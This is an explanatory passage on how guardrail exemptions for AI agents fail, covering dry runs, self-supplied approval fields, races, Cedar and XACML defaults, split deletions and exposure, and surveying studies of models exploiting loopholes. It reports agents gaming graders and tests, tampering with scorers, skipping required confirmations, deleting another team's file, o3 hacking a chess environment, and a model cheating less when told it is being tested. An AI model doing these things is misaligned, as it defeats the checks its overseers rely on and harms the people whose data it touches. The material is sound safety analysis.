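Even an accurate preview can go out of date. HashiCorp warns that other changes to a system may make the final effect differ from an earlier plan, and tells users to recheck the final plan before applying it. A clean dry run in the morning is therefore weak grounds for exempting the real command in the afternoon.

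### Server-side dry runs in Kubernetes

Kubernetes is an example of how far a system can enforce a dry run. Changes to a Kubernetes installation go through a central program, the API server, which checks each request and stores the result. A client can mark a request as a dry run. The server then fills in defaults, validates the request and returns the finished object as usual, but, according to Kubernetes (2019), it is guaranteed not to save the object.

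This guarantee is stronger than the one behind the invented exemption, because the API server both reads the dry-run mark and controls the storage. It therefore doesn't have to rely on the program that sent the request to prevent the save. The mark is a separate field in the request, so the word "dry-run" in a comment or a file name has no effect.

However, the guarantee covers only the server's own storage, and the server calls other software while handling a request. An organisation can add admission webhooks, outside services that inspect a request and may change or reject it. A webhook might also have side effects that the API server can't control, such as updating a record in another system.

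According to *Dynamic Admission Control*, Kubernetes deals with this by requiring whoever configures a webhook to declare either that calling it never has side effects or that it suppresses them during a dry run. If a dry-run request would reach a webhook without such a declaration, the API server doesn't call the webhook and the whole request fails. By default, the original design treated a webhook as not supporting dry runs. The designers also planned to check every built-in component that handles requests and to change those with side effects, such as the one that tracks resource quotas.

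So the API server ensures that it won't save the object and that no undeclared webhook takes part, but it doesn't check that the declarations are true. If a webhook sends an email on every request but its developer has declared that it has no side effects during dry runs, a dry-run request succeeds and the email goes out.

The invented company could copy most of this. Its database server could accept a dry-run mark on a deletion request and refuse to commit any request that carries one, whichever program sent it. The guardrail would then have to confirm that the request itself carried the mark, and the exemption would no longer depend on how `custdb` handles a flag. The company would still have to check whether anything else reacts to the request before the server discards it, such as a script that tells customers their accounts have closed.

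## How conditional exemptions fail

Unlike a text exemption, a conditional exemption can distinguish Monday's harmless `custdb delete tmp/export` from Friday's harmful one, because it depends on a fact about the circumstances, such as whether anyone approved the deletion. But the guardrail usually reads a value that a person or program recorded, rather than observing that fact directly. The value may be false, out of date or missing, or it may correctly record an approval that was given for a much smaller deletion.

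### Facts that the agent supplies

The invented guardrail allows a deletion if "the change was approved". Suppose the company adds an `approved` field to the deletion tool and exempts every call in which the field is true. The model fills in the fields of a tool call, so it can exempt its own deletion by setting `approved` to true. This condition is as easy to pass as a search for `tmp/`, although it looks stricter.

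MITRE's *CWE-807* classifies this mistake as reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision. One of its examples is a medical records program that skips the login check if the browser presents a cookie (a small stored value) named "authenticated". Anyone can set this cookie by hand, but the programmer assumed that only a successful login would create it. An agent can cause the same failure without an attacker, because a model that misreads a conversation may mark a deletion as approved.

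Other conditions have the same weakness:

| Condition | What the guardrail reads | How the value can be false |
|---|---|---|
| the deletion is routine cleanup | the reason given in the tool call | the model writes the reason |
| the database is a test copy | a variable set to `test` | the agent changes the variable, or an engineer connects the program to the live database and forgets to update it |
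| a manager approved the deletion | a comment on a ticket | the agent, or an outsider, can post comments |

Even an accurate stated purpose is weak evidence that an action is safe, because an agent trying to remove duplicates can still remove the wrong records. The environment label is easier to fix, because the guardrail can check whether the connection reaches a server on a list of test servers, provided the agent can't edit that list.

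The source of a value isn't always obvious from the policy. In AWS's system for controlling agents' tool calls, a condition can refer to the tool's parameters, which the model writes, or to the user's OAuth token, a credential that a login service issues. An auditor has to trace each value to its source. Even the time of day can come from the request itself. If a request written for XACML, a policy language from the standards body OASIS, already contains a value for the current time, OASIS (2013) requires the software to use that value instead of supplying its own. An exemption limited to office hours then depends on the program that builds the request to provide the correct time.

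*LEANGUARD* treats the whole tool call as untrusted and takes its facts from a database snapshot and its own log. In one example, text planted in a tool's output says the customer has already approved an exchange, and the agent tries to bill the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The guardrail blocks the call because it has no record of a confirmation and the card isn't on the customer's account. Agents also skip confirmation even when no text has been planted. Of the 1,702 calls that *LEANGUARD* stopped on τ²-bench, 338 were changes the customer hadn't confirmed.

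The proofs in *LEANGUARD* don't cover the step that turns a customer's "yes, go ahead" into a record. In the experiments, a separate model performed this step and sometimes got it wrong. The agent also must not be able to change the record or the guardrail's settings.

### Approvals that cover more than the person agreed to

A genuine approval can still let the wrong action through. For example, a manager might approve a ticket to delete 12 duplicate customer records. If the guardrail checks only whether the session has an approved ticket, the agent can then run `custdb delete --all`.

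Write *A* for the set of records the manager agreed to delete and *D* for the set the command would delete. The approval covers the command only if every record in *D* is also in *A*:

> The exemption needs *D* ⊆ *A*, but the guardrail checks only that *A* is not empty.

The set can also grow after the approval. The manager might approve deleting "inactive customers" on Monday, when 12 customers fit that description, and a fault in the activity log could make 4,000 fit it by Friday. An approval with no limit on its use can also authorise deleting the records again after somebody restores them.

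Approvals attached to names can similarly pass to the wrong person or resource when a name is reused. Cedar's documentation gives the example of a user, `jane`, who leaves a company. If the company later gives that user name to somebody else, they get everything that the old policies still allow `jane`. The documentation therefore recommends identifiers that are never reused. An exemption for a named test database has the same problem if an engineer can delete the database and give its name to a live one.

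*LEANGUARD* ties each approval to the exact action and arguments, the resource, the details the user saw and the state of the relevant data at the time. Each approval works only once, and an approval for 12 records can't cover a thirteenth.

The drawback is that a cleanup in 40 batches needs 40 confirmations, which can cause approval fatigue. At the other extreme, one approval under Claude Code's "don't ask again" rules covers every later command that begins with the same words. A compromise would be to let one approval cover a fixed list of records across several commands. This works only if the guardrail can determine *D* before the command runs, which is easy when the command lists record numbers but may be impossible when it runs a script.

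### Facts that change before the action runs

A guardrail checks a condition before the action runs, and the condition can change in between. If it no longer holds when a deletion runs, the deletion is unsafe even though it passed the check. MITRE's *CWE-367* calls this a time-of-check time-of-use race condition.

In one of its examples, a program with administrator rights checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. Between those steps, the user replaces the file with a link to one they aren't allowed to change. The check was correct when the program made it, but the program then opens a different file.

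The invented company could have the same problem with its test database. The guardrail reads a settings file, finds that `custdb` connects to the test database, and allows the deletion. `custdb` then starts and reads the settings file again. If an engineer or a command that the agent left running has meanwhile changed the file to connect `custdb` to the live database, the deletion happens there.

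Human approval can stretch the gap between the check and the action from milliseconds to hours. A manager might approve a list of inactive customers at noon for a deletion that runs at midnight, and some of them may place orders in between. It is hard to say how often such gaps cause harm. MITRE notes that people seldom report cases that don't involve file links, although such cases are likely to occur.

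The entry's most basic advice is to avoid checking before use, because the check can give false confidence. Taken literally, that would rule out guardrails, but a tool can often make the check part of the action. For example, it can send the database a single request to delete a customer only if the customer is still inactive. The database can then test the condition and delete the record in one indivisible step.

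When that isn't possible, the software can lock the data before the check and keep it locked until the action finishes. Locking the data after the check is too late, since it may already have changed. MITRE also suggests shortening the time between the check and the action, which makes a harmful change less likely but still possible. It also suggests checking the result afterwards. For deletions, a later check helps only if the company can restore the records.

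*LEANGUARD* handles long gaps between authorisation and action by computing a fingerprint of the data on which the authorisation depends. If the data changes between noon and midnight, the fingerprint no longer matches and the noon confirmation is no longer valid. The data could still change between the comparison and the tool's action, unless the database itself rejects requests with an old fingerprint. XACML, an OASIS standard, offers more limited protection. It requires each value to stay fixed while the software evaluates a request, which prevents two rules from using different values but doesn't protect against changes after the decision.

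### Missing facts and conflicting rules

The approval service may be down when the agent asks to delete a record, and the guardrail then has no value for "approved". Suppose one rule permits the agent to delete records in general, and another forbids deletion unless condition *C* holds:

| *C* | "Forbid unless *C*" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| true | does not apply | lets the deletion through |
| false | applies | blocks the deletion |
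| unknown | undetermined | depends on the software |

In Cedar, the prohibition could look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"deleteRecords", resource)
unless { context.approved };
```

If the request contains no value called `approved`, for example because the approval service is down, evaluating this policy produces an error. Cedar ignores policies that produce errors, so the prohibition no longer applies and the general permission allows the deletion without approval.

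This behaviour is deliberate. A test in Cedar's source code combines a policy that permits everything with one that forbids actions when a certain value equals 2. The request lacks that value, and the expected answer is Allow. According to comments in the code, the developers debated other ways of handling errors, but skipping the policy is the only one they implemented.

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) counts default denial among the language's safety features, along with the rule that a prohibition always overrides a permission. Neither helps here, because the faulty prohibition has been skipped and the general permission still matches the request. Default denial makes it safe to skip a faulty permission, but not a faulty prohibition.

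The author can fix the rule by testing whether the value exists before using it:

```
unless { context has approved && context.approved };
```

A missing approval now makes the condition false, so the prohibition applies. Cedar also has a validator, which checks policies against a schema that describes the data requests should contain. According to Cedar's documentation, the validator detects when a policy uses an optional value without checking that it is present. But if the schema lists `approved` as required, the original rule passes validation, and it is safe only if every request matches the schema.

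XACML leaves more of these choices to the people who configure it. One component evaluates the policy and returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule matched) or Indeterminate (it couldn't decide), and another enforces the decision. The policy author can choose whether a missing value counts as an error or as an empty collection. If it counts as an empty collection, a test for "approved" returns false, so "forbid unless approved" blocks the deletion. If it counts as an error, the prohibition becomes Indeterminate, and the outcome depends on how the evaluator combines rules and how the enforcer handles an Indeterminate decision.

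The table shows what happens to a deletion that the general rule permits. The XACML rows apply when a missing value counts as an error.

| System and setting | *C* true | *C* false | *C* unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, no test for existence | lets through | blocks | lets through |
| Cedar, with a test for existence | lets through | blocks | blocks |
| XACML, deny-overrides, enforcer denies unless the answer is Permit | lets through | blocks | blocks |
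| XACML, deny-overrides, enforcer permits unless the answer is Deny | lets through | blocks | lets through |
| XACML, permit-unless-deny | lets through | blocks | lets through |
| XACML, permit-overrides or deny-unless-permit | lets through | lets through | lets through |
| *LEANGUARD* | lets through | blocks | blocks |

Under deny-overrides, a single Deny outweighs any number of Permits, and permit-overrides does the reverse. Despite its strict-sounding name, deny-unless-permit returns Permit as soon as any rule does, so the general permission overrides the prohibition even when the guardrail has a record that the manager refused. Deny-unless-permit is safe only if the policy's author replaces the general permission with "permit if approved".

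That rewriting would help in Cedar too. "Permit if approved", on its own, gives the same answers as "permit in general, but forbid unless approved" when the approval fact is present. When the fact is missing, Cedar skips the policy that checks it in both versions. Cedar then denies the request under the first version, which has no other permission, but allows it under the second because the general permission still applies.

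OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that develops XACML further, keeps XACML's four decisions and its main ways of combining rules. Both languages also offer first-applicable, in which the first rule that applies decides the result. A general permission listed above a prohibition therefore overrides it.

Counting a missing fact as false isn't always safe either. It works for "exempt if approved", but suppose the company exempts deletions of records unless they are under a legal hold (an order to preserve evidence). If the legal department's system is down and the guardrail counts the missing value as "no hold", the agent can delete the evidence. OASIS gives the example of a policy that grants access unless the person is a credit risk. That information may be missing because a server is unavailable or because the person used privacy controls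 to withhold it.

Sometimes an exemption fails because the fact it depends on goes by another name. An OASIS standard describes an engineering department in which everyone except secretaries may change source code. After a merger, the department also includes administrative assistants. The rule was meant to exclude them too, but they gain access because nobody updated the wording. The standard recommends avoiding such negative rules where possible.

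*LEANGUARD* avoids both problems by treating a missing fact as an error rather than as false, and by denying any call whose evaluation contains a relevant error. Of the 1,702 calls it stopped on τ²-bench, 72 involved faults in the software that collects the facts and passes them to the guardrail.

A guardrail this strict also blocks harmless work when approvals are hard to get. On another benchmark, DTap, the researchers gave agents permission to read but no way to obtain approval for changes. The guardrail cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required a change, success on them stayed at about 75%. A company that blocks actions whenever an approval is missing therefore needs a reliable way to supply approvals, or users will have a strong reason to switch the guardrail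 off.

### Exemptions that are harmless one at a time

Suppose the company exempts moving records between folders, because a move destroys nothing. It also exempts deletions inside `tmp/`. An agent can then move the live customer records into `tmp/` and empty the folder, and the guardrail allows both steps.

If *P* again means "harmless", *w*₀ is the state of the system before the move and *w*₁ is its state afterwards, then:

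> *P(move, w*₀*)* and *P(delete, w*₀*)* both hold, but *P(delete, w*₁*)* fails.

The exemption for deletions relies on an assumption about the contents of `tmp/`, and the exemption for moves lets the agent make that assumption false. The agent can cause the harm without planning to. It might move the records into `tmp/` to make room, then clear temporary files an hour later as part of a different task.

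Information can also pass through the agent itself. One exemption might let it read customer records, since reading changes nothing, and another might let it post messages to a supplier's website, since ordinary messages are harmless. The agent can then copy a record into a message. A guardrail that checks each call separately may be unable to determine where the message's text came from.

Reviewing exemptions one at a time won't reveal these problems, and reviewing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Twenty exemptions give 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 sequences of three, counting repeats. An auditor can narrow the search by writing down what each exemption assumes and checking which other exemptions let the agent change it.

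A guardrail with a record of past actions can block some harmful sequences. For example, it could refuse to delete anything from `tmp/` that the agent had moved there from a live folder. Rules in *LEANGUARD* can require that an event happened earlier, happened immediately before, or started a condition that has held ever since. On τ²-bench, 411 of the calls *LEANGUARD* stopped lacked a required earlier event or came in the wrong order, mostly because the agent acted before verifying the customer's identity or looking up the record. The researchers had anticipated these sequences, and someone would likewise have to think of "move, then delete" before writing a rule against it.

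### Thresholds and split actions

Suppose the company exempts any command that deletes at most 100 records. An agent can then delete 4,000 records without approval by issuing 40 commands that delete 100 each. Lowering the threshold to 10 raises the number of commands to 400, which software can still issue easily. Programs often process large jobs in batches, so the agent may split the deletion without intending to avoid the rule.

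The guardrail can limit the total instead. If *S* is the number of records the agent has already deleted in the current period and *n* is the number in the proposed command, then the exemption applies only if:

> *S* + *n* ≤ *L*

With a limit *L* of 100 a day, deleting 4,000 records takes 40 days, which gives people time to notice. But if the total resets at midnight, the agent can delete 100 records at 23:59 and 100 more at 00:01, so a rolling 24-hour period is safer. If each session has its own total, a new session resets it, and if each agent has its own, five agents can delete 500 records a day. A single total for the whole database prevents both problems, but one agent can then use up the allowance that another needs for harmless work.

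A limit on total deletions can also fail if the guardrail counts them too late. Suppose two commands, each deleting 60 records, arrive together. If the guardrail adds a deletion to the total only after it succeeds, it checks both commands against *S* = 0 and allows both, for a total of 120. *LEANGUARD* avoids this by reserving the allowance before the tool runs. If the tool never reports a result, the reservation stays in place, because the action may have succeeded and only the confirmation been lost.

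To keep a running total, a guardrail must also be able to determine *n*. A script that deletes records in a loop may look like a single command with no number in it. *LEANGUARD* blocks tools whose effects it can't determine, including general shell commands, and these accounted for 13% of the calls it stopped during attacks on DTap. A guardrail that lets such commands through may count thousands of deletions as one.

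## Whether models find loopholes in training and in tests

The break-even calculation depends on *s*, the share of harmful actions that an agent or an attacker reshapes to fit an exemption. None of the experiments below measures *s*, because none puts an exemption in an agent's guardrail and counts the harmful actions that use it. They test models on related problems: ambiguous instructions, simulated regulations, flawed graders and tasks with shortcuts. Models found gaps in all four, some far more often than others.

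### What it takes to exploit a loophole

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) lists four conditions for exploiting a loophole on purpose, taken from research on children. The agent must have its own goal, infer the other party's goal, recognise that the two conflict, and notice an ambiguity in the instruction. In the invented company, the agent's goal might be to finish a cleanup by deleting 4,000 records. It would have to infer that the company wants to keep some of them, recognise that this conflicts with its goal, and notice that "contains `tmp/`" is looser than "deletes only temporary files".

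Training can also produce this behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs and the training procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. If a flawed check rewards a worthless output, the model will produce that output more often, whether or not it understands what the check was for. Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a goal or rule while defeating its purpose, whether or not the behaviour comes from training. Reward hacking is the kind of specification gaming in which a model gets a high training score without doing the intended task.

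*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) traces research on the problem to papers from 2016 and 2020 about reinforcement-learning agents that exploited their reward functions. By 2025, language models were doing similar things in tests. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a test in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 to win at chess against a program it couldn't beat. The model hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs.

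Choi and colleagues tested whether models could meet all four requirements. Their models are now old, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but the design is unusually clean. In the simplest experiment, the agent holds objects, such as gold rings, and is told to keep as many as possible while complying with the user. The user asks for "some" of them. Giving two or more counts as complying, and giving none counts as refusing. Giving exactly one counts as exploiting the loophole, because people who ask for "some" rings almost always want more than one.

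Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials (66%). When Choi and colleagues asked it separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it answered correctly every time, so it hadn't misunderstood the request. It generally gave one object whether it had 10 or 10,000, and whether the objects were cheap or expensive, although the researchers had expected models to give more paper clips than sports cars.

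Several small models trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's step-by-step reasoning tended to give more than one object. Choi and colleagues suggested that the extra reasoning that helps with mathematics might not help a model exploit loopholes. That can't be true of reasoning models in general, because o3 is also a reasoning model and it did exploit them.

A second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", which can be read two ways depending on how the terms are grouped. For example, a tax rule might apply to people who live in Texas and are married or have donated to charity. The agent had to work out a client's tax, and the researchers swapped the tax rates in half the cases to see whether it switched readings to keep the bill low. The larger models sometimes did. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity most, but far less than it could have.

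The tax results are hard to interpret, though, because many models didn't identify a conflict between the lower tax and what the government wanted. Llama-3.1-70B predicted only about 7% of the time that the government would prefer the higher tax, and other models' reasoning cited the economic damage that high rates can do. A model that predicts the government would prefer people to pay less isn't exploiting a loophole when it picks the lower rate. A card game with the same kind of ambiguous rule avoids this problem, since all the larger models correctly predicted that an opponent would want them to score fewer points. The results were similar. In one transcript, Claude worked out that it had earned 10 points. It then looked for a valid reading of the rule that would give it 90, because its instructions were to get the maximum, and claimed 90.

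In all of these trials, the prompt gave the agent a selfish goal, and the agent answered once without feedback. A guardrail can create a conflict without such a prompt, because even an agent with an ordinary task has a goal that a refusal obstructs.

### Regulations with the patches removed

Legal rules, like guardrail rules, have thresholds and exceptions that people can satisfy while defeating the rule's purpose. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems, to test whether reinforcement learning would lead a model to find such loopholes without being asked to.

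Thirty-two of the systems come from real rules, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets, that were later amended to close a loophole. The researchers removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. For another 20 systems, a language model wrote rules around a planted loophole, and people checked and refined them. The last 20 are rewritten versions of those, with the same structure but set in fictional worlds.

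Training repeats four steps:

1. The model in training, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring guide and writes several plans for getting a high score.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their effects from a written description of the system, and computes a score. The model in training never sees the list or the description.
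3. Plans that break a patch earn nothing. Valid plans earn more the higher they score relative to the others, with a bonus for beating the best score so far, and training makes the better-rewarded plans more likely.
4. The software turns each successful exploit into a new patch and adds it to the rules for the next round.

The main measure is the share of the patches in the answer key that match at least one of the model's plans. Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that leave the model's weights alone and use the same number of attempts:

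| Method | Real rules (32) | Planted loopholes (20) | Fictional versions (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the latest patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolving the prompts | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the real rules, reinforcement learning matched 7.5 percentage points more of the patches than plain sampling did, and 91% of its plans matched some real patch, against 84% for plain sampling. But plain sampling already matched more than half of the patches, and on the fictional systems it did better than reinforcement learning by 8.5 points. So the untrained model could find most of these gaps once it had a score to maximise. This is worrying for a guardrail's maintainer, because an agent may find the loophole in a particular exemption without any practice against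 it.

Some of the matches probably occurred because the model had read about the real loopholes, which news reports and forums discuss at length. In the airline system, one plan was to book a flight that connects in the traveller's real destination and skip the last leg, carry only hand luggage (because checked bags go on to the final airport), and leave the frequent-flyer account off the booking. Many travellers know these tricks. That plan alone matched nine of the ten amendments in the answer key, so one broad plan can produce most of a high score. Memory is a weaker explanation for the planted loopholes, and plain sampling still found 44% of those.

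#### What happened after each patch

Models kept finding new loopholes after earlier ones were patched. In the system based on US drug-patent law, the first patch from training closed a gap that had let drug companies obtain several 30-month delays against the same generic competitor. Congress closed that gap in the actual law in 2003. Later patches limited payments to competitors for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Patches after that limited practices that no law yet restricts, though bills in Congress would.

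Liu and colleagues also extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the systems. The model found 219 distinct loopholes, and the software added 198 patches. Many patches addressed an exploit's wording but not its mechanism, so later plans could comply with the patched rules and still work in much the same way. Patching the `tmp/` exemption to ignore comments has the same weakness if the agent can still put `tmp/` in a log file's name.

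The patches did reduce the gains from exploitation. In most of the five systems, scores peaked early and then declined, and in four the pass rate in the final round was zero.

Other countermeasures did little. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring guide by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many the model eventually found. On three high-stakes systems, the strongest change to the training method reduced the share of matched patches from 70% to 57% by making the model's plans less varied. When asked to criticise its own plans, the model flagged only 37% of the exploits. It often refused direct requests for loopholes but almost never refused requests to maximise a score, even though the resulting plans also exploited loopholes.

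#### How far to trust the judge and the simulator

Gemini 3 Flash both ran the simulations and judged whether plans matched patches. Errors in either role could distort the results, so Liu and colleagues checked both. On 100 pairs of plans and patches, Gemini agreed with the final human label 93 times. The task isn't easy, since a third person had to settle the human label for 17 of the pairs. Gemini sometimes counted a plan as a match when it merely did what the patch required, and sometimes missed a match when the patch removed a condition the plan depended on without naming that condition. Reviewers also accepted about 90% of a sample of the simulator's translations from plans into actions.

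These checks support the broad finding that the model's plans match many real amendments. The judge's 7% error rate matters more when comparing methods. The errors would cancel out if the judge made the same mistakes about every method's plans, but if it favoured one style of plan, a measured lead of 7.5 points could be too large or too small.

A harder problem is that the model might have learned what the simulator rewards instead of how to exploit the rules. The researchers tested this by asking it which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and it couldn't reliably pick the right one. That is decent evidence against the worry, though a model can learn to produce what a grader rewards without being able to predict the grader's choices. A plan that works in the simulation might also fail against a real airline or court. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism,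 not an estimate of real damage.

The same training procedure gave similar results with four other models, which matched between 46% and 52% of the real patches. All four did worse than the main model with plain sampling, so these runs show that other models can find the gaps, but not that they learned to do so through training.

SocioHack also puts the full rules and every patch in the prompt. Some agents can likewise read their own guardrail's configuration, but others see only which of their commands it blocks and have to infer the exemption from that.

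### Which flaw a model exploits first

Most guardrails have more than one loophole. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows why the one an agent uses may not be the one that lets the most through.

When software can't check a model's answers by a fixed rule, developers often have a second language model compare each answer with the correct one. One study found that some of these graders accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". One Qwen model released in 2026 accepted "{" as the answer to 85% of the mathematics problems in the test, while a newer model in the same family accepted almost no such answers.

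Suppose a model produces a worthless pattern in a share *p* of its answers, and the grader wrongly accepts the pattern in a share *f* of cases. Then:

> exposure = *p* × *f*

Lyu and colleagues call *f* the false positive rate because a grader's "positive" is an acceptance. For a guardrail, a wrong acceptance is a false negative. With 256 answers in each training step, the expected number of worthless answers rewarded is 256 × *p* × *f*.

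The argument for multiplying the two is that training can reinforce a pattern only when the model produces it and the grader rewards it. Training won't reinforce a pattern the model never produces, even if the grader would always accept it, or one the model produces often but the grader never rewards. If patterns need roughly the same number of rewards to take over, the one rewarded most often should take over first.

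#### The experiment

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems in 36 main runs, using seven graders and a fixed list of 14 worthless patterns. Before each run, they measured *p* and *f* for every pattern and recorded which one had the highest exposure. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test answers that used it successfully rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

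A pattern took hold in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure (the product of *f* and *p*). It had the highest *f* in only 6 of those runs and the highest *p* in only 2. In 5 runs it had neither, so only its exposure distinguished it from the other patterns.

However, Lyu and colleagues had planted the patterns, because the small model almost never produced them on its own. They first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by answers containing the 14 patterns in varying amounts. Without this step, only 19 of 174,760 answers contained a pattern, so even a grader that accepted them all would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. In the main runs, no pattern took hold at a rate below 1.92 per step, about 70 times higher. The model exploited a flaw in all three runs with planted patterns that were matched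 to controls, but in none of the three 300-step control runs without them.

The study is therefore good evidence about which flaw wins once a model produces several, but it gives almost no evidence about how often a model would produce one without seeding. The seeding was also heavy, though six further runs with only two planted patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, gave the same result. In each of these runs, one pattern had the higher *p* and the other the higher *f*, and the pattern with the higher exposure won.

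#### An example with two flaws

Suppose the invented company replaces its text exemption with a model that judges each deletion, and trains its agent in a copy of the system by rewarding every deletion the judge lets through. The judge wrongly accepts 61% of harmful deletions when the reason given is "temporary files", and 90% when it is "duplicates". At the start of training, 4% of the agent's attempts are harmful deletions with the reason "temporary files", and 1% are harmful deletions with the reason "duplicates". The two acceptance rates are those of two patterns in the exposure study, and the other numbers are invented.

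| Reason given | Share of attempts, *p* | Wrongly accepted, *f* | Exposure, *p* × *f* | Rewarded per 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "temporary files" | 4% | 61% | 2.44% | 6.2 |
| "duplicates" | 1% | 90% | 0.90% | 2.3 |

In the study's main runs, winning patterns had received between 234 and 804 rewards. If a pattern needs about 500 to become established, "temporary files" reaches that number after 80 steps and "duplicates" after 217. Both would probably take fewer steps in practice, because every reward makes the pattern slightly more common.

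So the agent exploits the less permissive flaw first. If the company had looked only at the judge, it would have fixed the 90% flaw first, and the agent would have exploited the other one just as early. The agent exploits the 90% flaw first only if it starts out giving "duplicates" as its reason in more than about 2.7% of attempts.

The model can still come to exploit the more permissive flaw later in training. In four of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the pattern that took over first had the lower *f* of the pair, and in three of those runs the other pattern had replaced it by the end. Once the first exploit fills most of the model's answers, a pattern that the grader accepts more often earns above-average reward, so training starts to favour it, provided the model still produces it occasionally.

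Closing one flaw may gain little time. In four additional runs, the researchers used a fixed rule to block one pattern. Blocking the most permissive pattern didn't change which one became dominant. Blocking the previously dominant pattern delayed exploitation by 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, and then a different pattern took over. Exposure had predicted the dominant pattern in three of the four runs. A team could use exposure to audit a check in advance, but it would have to measure its own agent as well as the check.

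#### Why difficulty mattered

All exploitation happened on hard problems. On easy ones, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 per step never took hold, so exposure alone can't explain the exploitation.

The reason seems to lie in how the training method, GRPO, assigns credit. It has the model answer each problem eight times and compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. If the grader accepts a share *q* of the eight answers, an accepted answer gets this much credit:

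> √(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

Early in training, the easily fooled graders accepted about a fifth of answers on hard problems, which gives an accepted answer a credit of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, which gives a credit of about 0.7. A worthless answer that passes therefore affects the model much more when its honest attempts are failing.

By analogy, a guardrail that blocks nearly every honest way of finishing a task might make an exploit more attractive to an agent in training. The experiment didn't test this, but it fits the banking study, in which GPT-4o made up excuses only after the researchers blocked its honest replies.

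Lyu and colleagues trained a single small model for 300 steps. Runs that share a seed also share a starting point, so the 12 runs with exploitation are less independent than they look. A larger model may also find patterns that aren't on the list. For an agent whose weights don't change during use, exposure is the expected share of attempts that the guardrail wrongly allows, with no training to amplify it. The amplification returns if the developer trains the next version on sessions that the guardrail let through.

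### How often current models cheat

Frontier agents often produce their first exploits without the help that Lyu's small model needed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy.

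Examples made cheating far more common. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. So *p* in the exposure formula depends on what an agent has seen as well as on the model. An agent that reads a shared log of commands that got past the guardrail may start producing more of them, even if its weights and the check stay the same.

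The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan calls this behaviour reward hacking, although the agents aren't in training during the test. The figures below come from the tracker and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

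| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, very similar to the invented company's problem, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

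Small differences in the table don't mean much, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. But the gap between 1% and 60% is much too large to be chance, so the same exemption could be fairly safe with one model and very unsafe with another. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A low rate of cheating in a test may also not carry over to ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 was known to cheat and added one line to the prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. With the same line, the earlier Fable 5.1 changed little, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls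 it very tentative. If the result holds up, a model that recognises a test without being told could cheat less there than it does elsewhere.

Other testers also find widespread cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so in about 14% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

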